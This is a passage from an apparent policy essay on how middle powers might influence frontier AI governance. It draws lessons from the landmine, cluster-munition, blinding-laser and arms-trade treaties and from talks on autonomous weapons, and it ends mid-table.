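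Leicht also worries about jobs. If AI replaces American workers, their government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. A middle power whose workers lose their income to an American company cannot do the same. Leicht thinks people can joke about a gap of three percentage points in growth between the United States and Europe, but that a gap of ten would threaten Europe's future. He also fears war, because a country that gets powerful AI before its neighbour may attack while the advantage lasts.

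In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) turn this into a positive strategy. They argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The strategy, co-written by Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House, should appeal to a finance minister because a hospital can benefit from a good model no matter which country developed it, and using a model costs far less than building one.

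But a country that relies on foreign models has more to lose if it is cut off. Four months after the paper appeared, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American directive ended foreign access until the government relented. Leicht has suggested that countries protect themselves by building data centres and renting the capacity to American companies, in return for a promise that they can buy any model sold in the United States. The countries would sign contracts with the companies rather than a treaty with the American government, so that the companies would have a financial reason to lobby against the next cut-off.

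*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) treats adoption as only one possible strategy. The best choice depends on how fast the most advanced models improve and how much better they are than open-source or other cheap alternatives (the "frontier premium"). Each factor can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

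In Chokepoint World, progress is fast, and one company or a small group has a large lead with systems that others cannot copy. American export controls keep China short of chips. American security agencies then restrict the best models, and allies may get access only for some government agencies. A country in this position needs something the United States would be reluctant to lose, such as a place in the AI supply chain. Adoption is safer when the lead is small, because nobody can take away a good model that a country has already downloaded.

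Governments cannot know which scenario they will face, so the Carnegie researchers recommend strategies that work in several. They find that supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost all of them, and cite Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Taiwan's example is encouraging, but a country that started now might have to wait decades for comparable leverage. The researchers want chokepoints mainly to secure access to AI and, like Leicht, offer little to a government that wants to slow AI development.

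### Whether middle powers can act together

The *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman has doubts about the coalition itself. His November 2026 column appeared in English as The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) and in Spanish as Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*. He wrote it after Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. The three leaders agreed on nothing important, but Rachman found the meeting chilling because of who attended and who did not.

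At Davos earlier in the year, Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together or find themselves "on the menu". Canada has since joined an EU defence-buying programme and negotiated a trade treaty with Southeast Asian countries. Rachman grants that such cooperation has achieved something. European countries replaced the American money Ukraine lost, and Britain, Japan and Italy are developing a fighter aircraft together.

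He thinks technology, energy and diplomacy will still hold middle powers back. Investors recently valued Mistral, often called Europe's leading AI company, at about $24 billion. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, more than sixty times as much. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have made Europe more dependent on American fuel, and if it switches to renewable energy it will need Chinese batteries and solar panels. A great power that dislikes a European AI rule can therefore retaliate by restricting supplies of whatever Europe needs most.

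Middle powers do not negotiate as a single bloc. For the talks on ending the war in Ukraine, the Europeans proposed a team representing five countries, the European Commission and the European Council, while each of the other parties could send one president or foreign minister. Japan and South Korea have a long history of strained relations, Brazil and Argentina have presidents from opposite ends of the political spectrum, and India would object to being called a middle power. A coalition on AI would need most of these governments to agree on a demand and stick to it under pressure.

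The Indian columnist Tewari makes a similar diagnosis in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, but sees it as a reason for middle powers to cooperate more. He writes that they depend on a great-power order they "critique but cannot mould", and sees the potential for a "G-2" of the United States and China that exploits the two countries' lead in technology. Rachman does not call cooperation pointless, but he expects less from it than Carney does. Leicht's doubts are narrower than Rachman's. He would welcome an alliance of middle powers that pursued its own interests, and objects mainly to using one to restrain American AI.

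### The American and Chinese talks

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with no other country taking part, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI.

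The United States and China have not settled much about their AI dialogue. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi's public remarks were more cautious and stressed human control.

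The United States and China have discussed military AI without the rest of the world, but they have not shown that they will restrain it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites an interview in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what the two countries' leaders agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

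Other governments pressed the two great powers to talk. On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the countries with the most advanced AI to set up contacts, exchange information and agree on common guardrails, according to The Tribune's *International cooperation is more necessary than ever*. He cited the Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Around the same time, leaders of more than 20 countries called for safety measures, according to La Gaceta's *Desarrollo de la IA*, but neither great power signed the call.

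These appeals came too late to have started the process. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traces the plan to a May summit where Trump and Xi agreed to launch talks between their governments. By July, officials were already choosing dates. The appeals may have made it more embarrassing to leave the summit with nothing on AI, but no direct evidence shows that they changed the outcome.

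Chinese state media and commentators said Washington asked for talks because it feared losing ground after China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). This explanation flatters China, and the partnerships came two months after the May agreement, so they could at most have made the Americans more eager to talk. If they did, smaller countries had some influence through their choice of partner, though they probably chose China to get access to technology rather than to make the great powers discuss safety.

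The summer's incidents with AI agents probably had more effect on the agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's suggested topics for future talks included uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In the same report, a Chinese spokesman welcomed the talks but asked for the UN to have a central role.

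### Replies to the sceptics

Leicht wrote his essay before these incidents, and the politics of AI safety has changed since. Leading American AI companies have warned that the technology could threaten humanity, so opponents will find it harder to dismiss the concern as a European import. Governments outside Europe also share the concern. In November Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety whose participants wanted shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. A government can evidently ask for safety and access at once, which weakens Leicht's claim that advocates who seek global restraint must neglect their country's interests.

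Alarm abroad has not made the American government more willing to accept foreign rules. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Some American politicians disagree with him, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she wants Congress to act, and Leicht never denied that Americans could regulate their own companies. Leicht's view of the UN also stands, because Guterres urged governments in Barbados to develop an international framework within a year but could not oblige either great power to take part.

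Leicht expects the European Commission to give way when a requirement becomes expensive, but the Commission has not yet imposed one that would test this prediction. It has begun using its powers over AI developers publicly, which counts against the idea that foreign regulation works only when it goes unnoticed, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

Critics can also reject the choice between preparing at home and seeking influence abroad. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. To defend its networks against AI cyberattacks, a government needs people who can test models and exchange incident reports with other countries. The same people could check what a developer says about its safeguards. Some defences may also need the best available model, and the United States has shown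 that it can withdraw one overnight. Even a country that cares only about resilience therefore needs some bargaining power. An advocacy group with ten employees and a reputation to protect does face the choice Leicht describes, but a national government can both prepare at home and seek influence abroad.

Leicht grants that countries with important positions in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage" over AI development. He calls using that leverage "economically suicidal", but thinks they might do it anyway if AI damaged them badly enough. He also thinks middle powers could influence development again if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests.

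A country that gains leverage by supplying American AI companies will lose more if those companies slow down, so it may be less willing to restrain them once it can. This may help explain why neither the Netherlands nor South Korea is known to have used its leverage to demand safer models.

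## Whether weapons bans influence outsiders and survive insecurity

Leicht doubts that other countries' rules can restrain an unwilling great power. The treaty banning landmines offers one way to check, because researchers have recorded what governments inside and outside it have done with their mines since it took effect in March 1999. If Bower is right that such a treaty makes open defiance harder even for governments that never join, those governments should have used, made and sold fewer mines than they would have without it. The treaty also has to keep restraining its own members when they feel threatened, and five of them have recently left.

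### What members and outsiders did with their mines

Most of the evidence comes from the campaigners' own annual survey. The campaigners have no right to inspect anything and work mainly from public information. They want the ban to succeed, though they report plenty of bad news about it. The table combines figures from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) with later ones from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the survey's 2026 edition.

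| Conduct of governments | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | More than 55 million mines destroyed; about 3.6 million left in Ukraine and Greece | Perhaps fewer than 50 million, over half of them Russian |
| Production | Ukraine | 15 states make mines or keep the option |
| Transfers to other states | None documented | None documented from 1999 until the United States supplied Ukraine in 2024 |
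| Recent use | Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia, which denies it | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia |

The estimated stockpiles of non-members have fallen sharply since 1999, when the campaign put them at about 160 million mines, but a revision to China's figure is nearly as large as the whole decline. The campaign once estimated that China had 110 million mines, and in 2014 China told the campaign that it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed 100 million mines or may never have had them, so it is unclear how much of the decline reflects the ban's influence. It is also unclear whether China's figure counts each mine inside a scatterable container or only the container.

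The near-disappearance of the trade is better evidence. At least nine non-members, including China, India, Russia and the United States, formally suspended exports. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines credits the stigma that the ban created. Stigma probably helped, but the treaty also removed most of the customers, so exporters lost little by stopping. The American moratorium dates from October 1992, five years before the treaty, so at most the early campaign prompted it. Iran claims to have stopped exporting in 1997, yet deminers in Afghanistan later found many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. In August 2025 Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types of mine for sale.

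More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. Most of those that stopped joined the treaty, but Egypt, Israel and Nepal did not. India did not stop, and its army received the first of 700,000 newly designed mines at the end of 2021. South Korea plans to start mass-producing an artillery-scattered mine around 2030.

Most non-members have laid no mines recently, but countries like Mongolia and Singapore have not been at war, so their restraint is little evidence that the ban influenced them. Non-members that were fighting have a poor record. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the survey began. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine, some made as recently as 2021.

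States outside the treaty still explain why they haven't joined. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed its annual resolution supporting the treaty with 173 states in favour, 14 abstaining and only Russia against. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had special security needs. These speeches fit Price's argument that the burden of proof has shifted. But several of these governments have given much the same explanation every year without joining, so having to justify the weapon has evidently not made it hard for them to keep. Votes in favour can also mislead. Myanmar has supported the resolution since 2022, but its ambassador in New York represents the government that the army overthrew in 2021.

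### What the casualty figures measure

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, or about 19 a day, the highest total since 2020. According to earlier editions of the survey, the daily number fell from roughly 25 in 1999 to nine in 2013, so the rise since then has reversed much of that improvement.

Two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar and Syria, account for just over half of the landmine casualties in 2025. Myanmar's casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*, and fell only slightly the following year. Syria's rose by more than half because refugees were returning to contaminated land, as The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) explains. Armies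 may have laid some of the mines that caused casualties in 2025 ten years earlier.

The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and from the home-made mines of armed groups, which governments cannot control by signing a treaty. In 2024 home-made mines hurt 2,077 people and factory-made anti-personnel mines hurt 1,540. The figure for factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011. Casualty figures therefore depend on where wars are happening and who is going home, as well as on whether the ban is working. But they do show that a treaty with more than 160 members has not protected people in the countries where armies use mines most.

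### American policy since 1992

The United States is the outsider whose behaviour gives Bower's argument the most support, although its official policy has changed with almost every president.

| Date | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Suspends exports |
| 1996 to 1998 | Bill Clinton | Gives up mines that do not self-destruct, except in Korea; later aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
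| February 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the plan to join; keeps self-destructing mines for use anywhere |
| 2014 | Barack Obama | Ends production, and use outside Korea |
| January 2020 | Donald Trump | Lets commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| June 2022 | Joe Biden | Restores Obama's limits |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden | Sends anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Reverses the earlier limits again |

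American forces scattered more than 100,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Over the next three decades, which included long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, their only known use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Although the United States had rejected the mine ban treaty, it came close to following the treaty's ban on use, under presidents who allowed the weapon as well as those who restricted it.

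The army also had practical reasons to avoid using mines. In 2002, US congressional auditors reported that some commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to use them because they feared injuring their own soldiers and slowing their advance. A fast-moving army with control of the air has little use for a weapon that closes off ground. The treaty may have made it easier for the army to do without mines, which its generals did not much want.

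The aid to Ukraine separates the two explanations better. A State Department spokesman confirmed that the American government had been sending anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not ban, "for some time" before it sent anti-personnel mines in November 2024. Both kinds could have helped Ukraine against the Russian army, but Ukraine had promised never to use anti-personnel mines, and Biden's own policy forbade exporting them. The treaty and the policy appear to have delayed the shipment. As Russian infantry kept advancing, Biden sent the mines anyway, five days before the treaty's members met in Cambodia for a review conference. At least 29 countries and the EU expressed concern. A second shipment followed within two weeks.

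The United States may also have ended its long abstention. Researchers examined images suggesting that American forces dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The suspected weapon, Gator, normally carries anti-personnel mines too, like the mixed systems that the United States tried to protect in 1997. The campaign lists the United States only as a possible user.

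### Norway repeats the method with cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives. Some of these explosives do not go off on landing and lie in fields like mines. In the summer of 2006, Israel fired cluster munitions containing up to four million small explosives into southern Lebanon, according to a UN estimate. That November, governments reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to negotiate a ban.

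Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded much as Axworthy had, by inviting willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, 46 of them agreed to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. A coalition of campaign groups worked alongside them through further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out.

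Several American allies that helped negotiate the Convention on Cluster Munitions wanted more protection for their armies than the landmine negotiators had allowed. The convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosives if each explosive can find a single target, has an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and meets other conditions. It also lets members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, although they must try to discourage that use. Campaigners disliked this clause, but some NATO members would probably not have joined without it.

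Britain entered negotiations on cluster munitions as one of the main opponents of a total ban. The political scientist Margarita Petrova explains how it became a supporter in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). British officials were willing to give up "dumb" cluster munitions but wanted to keep "smart" ones, including the M85, an artillery weapon whose small explosives were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to go off. By drawing this distinction, the officials accepted that harm to civilians should decide which weapons an army may have.

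Researchers then went to Lebanon and found that about one in ten of the M85's explosives had failed there, far more than tests had suggested. British officials could question the research, but they could no longer easily say that failure rates didn't matter. Newspapers and retired officers joined the criticism. Petrova thinks governments also respond to the prospect of praise, and campaigners offered Britain the chance to look like a leader. On 28 May 2008, two days before the conference adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up both of Britain's remaining types of cluster munition, including the M85.

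This is good evidence that a government can be pressured into acting on its public claims, because the defence ministry wanted to keep the weapon. But Britain had told its public that it cared about the harm, and its press and parliament were free to check. A government that never makes such a claim, or that jails people who examine it, faces little of this pressure.

By the end of 2023, members of the convention had destroyed all the cluster munitions they had declared, about 1.5 million weapons containing 179 million small explosives. But MAG (2026), the British demining charity that helped found the landmine campaign, cites an assessment that no member was on track to meet its clearance obligations by the review conference of September 2026.

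The ban on cluster munitions has affected the United States, which has not joined it, much as the landmine ban did. For many years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the only known American use of cluster munitions was a 2009 strike in Yemen. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using the least reliable types after 2018, but it withdrew the promise in 2017. In July 2023, with ordinary artillery shells running short, Biden began sending cluster shells to Ukraine. Several allies that had joined the ban said they disagreed, but the shipments continued.

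Russia had used cluster munitions in Ukraine from the first days of its invasion in 2022, and Ukraine used them too. Neither country belongs to the convention. Before the American shells arrived, Ukraine's defence minister promised to keep them out of cities, record where they fell and clear them up afterwards. Such promises may well save lives. They also suggest that stigma makes a government that badly wants a weapon explain itself and accept conditions, but does not stop it from getting the weapon.

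### Five governments leave the landmine treaty

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its parliament voted to do so in July 2024, its government gave notice on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Its leaders said that Russia was using the weapon freely and that Lithuania needed every effective means of defence.

Twelve days later the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. No state had ever left that treaty. The ministers wrote that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced on 1 April that it would follow. Its prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security.

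The three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal together on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect exactly six months after notice.

Some of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Latvia's studied withdrawal in January 2024 and advised against it. Their commander said other weapons did the job better and minefields needed constant guarding. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his forces could defend the country without mines. The Finnish military wrote in 2022 that it did not regard mines as a critical capability.

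Russia had already invaded Ukraine when all three gave this advice, so the invasion alone cannot explain the change. The generals may have learned more from the fighting, where mines slowed attacks by both sides. Finland completed a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it. Politicians may also have wanted to reassure voters and warn Moscow as American protection looked less certain. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines stresses the earlier military advice because it supports the campaign's view that the withdrawals were unnecessary. But governments are entitled to prepare for a worse war than their generals expected a year earlier.

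The consequences will be practical as well as symbolic. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, which on current estimates would give it the second-largest stock in the world, after Russia's. Polish officials have suggested exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028.

The five may have hurried because of the treaty's exit rule. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war when the six months end, it remains a member until the war ends. The drafters meant to stop governments from dropping the ban as soon as they wanted to lay mines. A government that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

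At least 22 treaty members, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General expressed concern, but the five governments still left. The campaign itself called the public reaction "relatively muted". Still, the departures have not yet spread. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. After these changes, the treaty had 162 members in November 2026.

After leaving the landmine treaty, Finland helped lead the call for control of frontier AI. The two positions don't really conflict. Finland has a long border with Russia and no frontier AI developer, so it gives up much less by supporting limits on AI than by keeping its promise on mines. But most members of the landmine treaty also thought they were giving up little when they joined, and a country that signs an AI agreement while it has no powerful models may reconsider once it wants one for its defence.

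### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty during its war with Russia, so on 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension. It bans anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and does not let members make exceptions for themselves.

Ukraine's draft law relied on a general rule that a state may sometimes suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that when it joined the mine ban treaty, it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it. In Ukraine's view, Russia's invasion destroyed that basis for giving up mines.

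Human Rights Watch and the campaign reply that governments wrote the landmine treaty specifically for war, so an outbreak of war cannot be an unforeseen change. They also argue that the rule on changed circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply in armed conflict. That is less clear, because the Convention only leaves open questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The landmine treaty's own wording is the stronger objection to suspending the ban. If members could suspend a weapons ban whenever they were attacked, it would apply mainly to countries at peace.

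Ukraine has since used newly made mines, including some that its forces drop from drones. Volunteers openly raised money online to 3D-print mine casings, while the government officially reported to the treaty's members in April 2025 that Ukraine did not produce mines. Members have condemned Russia's use far more loudly than Ukraine's. Many are arming Ukraine and consider its cause just, so they are reluctant to shame it.

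### Why membership proves little by itself

Most of the treaty's 162 members have kept their promises, but many had little to give up. As of 2025, 67 had confirmed that they had never possessed anti-personnel mines, apart from some held for training, so their lack of stockpiles is not evidence that the treaty works. Some of the others joined because they had already decided to get rid of their mines. A simple comparison of members with non-members would credit the treaty with both groups' compliance.

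Political scientists call this problem selection. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined it using a commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. Beth Simmons had found that countries that made the commitment mostly kept it. Von Stein concluded that much of the difference between signatories and other countries came from the kind of country that signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. Researchers can make such comparisons only when they have enough similar countries and know what affected the decision to join. None of the most important countries outside the landmine ban (the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan) has a close match among its members.

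*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties work. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases. They found 224 studies that quantified treaties' effects and pooled the estimates from the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

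Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties that had an effect worked more through norms and social pressure among states than through slower legal processes, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of why governments follow each other. But the researchers also found that enforcement was the only design choice that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers to be cautious about new treaties in these other areas. They think those without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort and may do unintended harm.

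The review is a serious warning to anyone who wants to copy the landmine campaign, but it is weak evidence about weapons bans in particular. Its summary of results mentions security and humanitarian treaties as broad groups, with no separate finding for arms control. It could include only effects that someone had measured, and trade between two countries is much easier to measure than an army's decision not to lay mines during a war. If a pooled estimate shows no clear effect, the treaties may have failed, or the studies may have been too few or too different to detect one.

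The advice on enforcement also depends on what counts as enforcement. An early research plan for the project, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed fines, legal penalties and "naming and shaming". The landmine treaty involves plenty of naming and shaming, but it has no trade penalties like those in the chemical weapons convention, and more than 50 members have not passed adequate laws to punish violations at home.

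In July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers on the Cambodian border, Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to obtain an explanation from Cambodia, which is also a member of the mine ban treaty. A British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Cambodia answered in October and continued to deny laying them. Thailand could complain under the treaty, but nobody could compel Cambodia to admit inspectors quickly or punish it if the complaint was true.

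### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could learn more by comparing weapons than by comparing countries. Anti-vehicle mines suit this because the same armies buy them for similar purposes and the treaty does not ban them. If non-members cut their use, production and exports of anti-personnel mines after 1997 much more than those of anti-vehicle mines, general changes in warfare would not explain the difference well. The delay in American supplies to Ukraine is one such observation. A convincing study would need dozens from before and after the treaty, and a way to account for the different military value of the two weapons.

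*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used a related method to study a health treaty. It compared cigarette consumption after governments adopted the treaty with the earlier trend, and found no significant change in the worldwide decline. Landmine researchers lack equally good data over time because governments publish cigarette sales but keep mine stocks and minefields secret. Their estimates can be badly wrong, as China's revised figure shows.

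Military records would provide evidence that the numbers don't. The most useful would show an American, Indian or Israeli commander who had mines available, thought they would help, and was refused permission to use them because of what allies or the public would think. Records showing that commanders simply preferred other weapons would count against the treaty's influence. Many of the records on Afghanistan and Iraq are still classified.

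The five countries that left the landmine treaty may provide evidence sooner. If they keep their new mines in storage, publish strict rules for using them and return to the treaty when the danger passes, the norm against mines will have survived their departure. If Poland exports mines and other frightened governments buy them, the near-absence of trade in mines since the 1990s will look more like a result of safer times.

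## Whether to leave a forum where one state can block

The governments that banned landmines and cluster munitions got strict treaties by negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Those three might have joined a treaty negotiated within the convention, but only if they found its terms acceptable.

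A government choosing between a weak text with the great powers and a strong one without them needs to compare what each would change. A modest rule that binds a country with millions of mines can do more good than a strict rule that binds only countries with none. But the modest rule does no good if it permits everything that country already planned to do. A strict rule may also influence countries that don't join, though the landmine record suggests that this influence weakens when they badly want the weapon.

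In 1995 governments used the convention to ban blinding lasers. When negotiations on an arms trade treaty later deadlocked, they adopted it by a vote in another forum. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong beam can also wreck a tank's sensors or permanently blind a soldier looking through the sights. By the 1980s some armies were interested in lasers designed to blind people.

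Sweden and Switzerland decided to seek a ban on blinding weapons at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years. Some officials thought that blinding a soldier was kinder than killing him. Doctors answered that a destroyed retina cannot be repaired, that no artificial eye restores sight, and that a person blinded in an instant often suffers severe depression. The committee mostly made this case to governments in private and did not try to shame them. Human Rights Watch added public pressure, and France joined Sweden in pushing for negotiations.

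The American government at first opposed a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. In September 1995 it announced that its forces would not use them, and it became one of the ban's main supporters. Governments adopted the ban in Vienna that October as a new protocol to the convention.

States banned blinding lasers at the same conference that failed to agree on landmines. The same delegations worked under the same consensus rule, so the rule cannot explain why they banned one weapon and not the other. Armies had more to lose from a ban on mines. Most had mines in their stores and plans for using them, while hardly any had blinding lasers, and generals could imagine an enemy using a cheap version against their own soldiers.

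Britain and the United States also got the narrower wording they wanted. France and Germany had proposed to forbid deliberate blinding with any laser, but the American version, which forbade only weapons built for that purpose, prevailed in a closed meeting. The protocol therefore prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making or storing them. Armies may still aim lasers at sensors, even if they blind someone by accident.

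The United States, Russia and China all joined later, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. Perhaps none would have done so even without the ban, since lasers that disable equipment are more useful and remained legal. But the ban's supporters gave up only a broader prohibition that they had little hope of getting, and all the great powers accepted the narrower one before any of them depended on the weapon.

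### The Arms Trade Treaty

An arms trade treaty had to cover weapons that every government buys and many sell. Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms began the Control Arms campaign for such a treaty in 2003. They collected photographs of more than a million supporters as a petition. They asked governments to refuse sales that would probably contribute to atrocities, but not to ban any weapon.

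In 2006 Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya sponsored a General Assembly resolution to start work on the treaty. Britain was one of the world's largest arms exporters. Its companies already faced export rules and had an interest in seeing their competitors face them too. The Assembly passed the resolution that December by 153 votes to one, with the United States opposed and 24 countries abstaining.

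The Obama administration dropped that opposition in 2009, on condition that governments negotiate by consensus. The sponsors accepted the condition to keep the largest exporter in the negotiations, but it also gave every other country a veto. A conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty after the United States, among others, asked for more time. At the next conference, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text.

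The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which does not require consensus. On 2 April the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. The same three states had opposed it in March. Russia, China and India abstained, while the United States voted in favour. The United States had insisted on consensus for years, but the text now suited it, and the three opponents could not persuade it to defend their veto.

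The treaty covers major weapons such as tanks, aircraft and warships, as well as small arms. A member may not approve a sale if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In less clear cases it must assess the risk of serious harm and refuse if that risk is "overriding". Campaigners disliked that word because a government can nearly always find some benefit to peace and security to weigh against the risk.

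The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014 and has more than 110 members. Negotiators had accepted wording that suited the United States, which signed in 2013 but never ratified the treaty and announced in 2019 that it no longer intended to. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the treaty but joined in 2020.

Seven of the ten largest exporters of major weapons in 2020 to 2024 are members of the treaty: France, China, Germany, Italy, Britain, Spain and South Korea. The other three, the United States, Russia and Israel, are not. The United States alone made about 43% of all major weapons exports in that period, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

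There is little evidence that the treaty has reduced dangerous sales. It was never meant to shrink the arms trade as a whole, so we learn little from the institute's finding that the total volume was about the same in 2020 to 2024 as in 2010 to 2014. A fair test would look at sales to governments likely to misuse weapons, and the record there is discouraging, since Britain and France kept arming Saudi Arabia during its air war in Yemen.

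Campaigners have had more success in the courts. In 2019 English judges ruled that ministers had unlawfully approved arms sales to Saudi Arabia without properly assessing past violations in Yemen. The government stopped granting new licences, redid its assessment, and resumed a year later. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered an end to exports of F-35 fighter parts to Israel, though the supreme court later returned the decision to the government. Both countries already had similar European export rules, so the judges might well have ruled the same way without the treaty. Membership probably matters more for countries that had no such rules, but their exports are much smaller.

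### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Such weapons do not have to use AI. Some missile defences have worked this way for decades.

Ten organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and launched it publicly the next year. Several had belonged to the landmine campaign, and Jody Williams helped lead the new one. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in 2014, first in informal meetings and from 2017 in a group of government experts. For years the group was allowed only to discuss the weapons and report back.

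Campaigners and sympathetic governments, led by Austria, therefore also went to the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, approved a resolution on the subject in 2023, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It has approved another each year since. The full Assembly normally votes on each resolution some weeks after the committee does.

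| Year | First Committee, for and against | Whole Assembly, for and against | United States |
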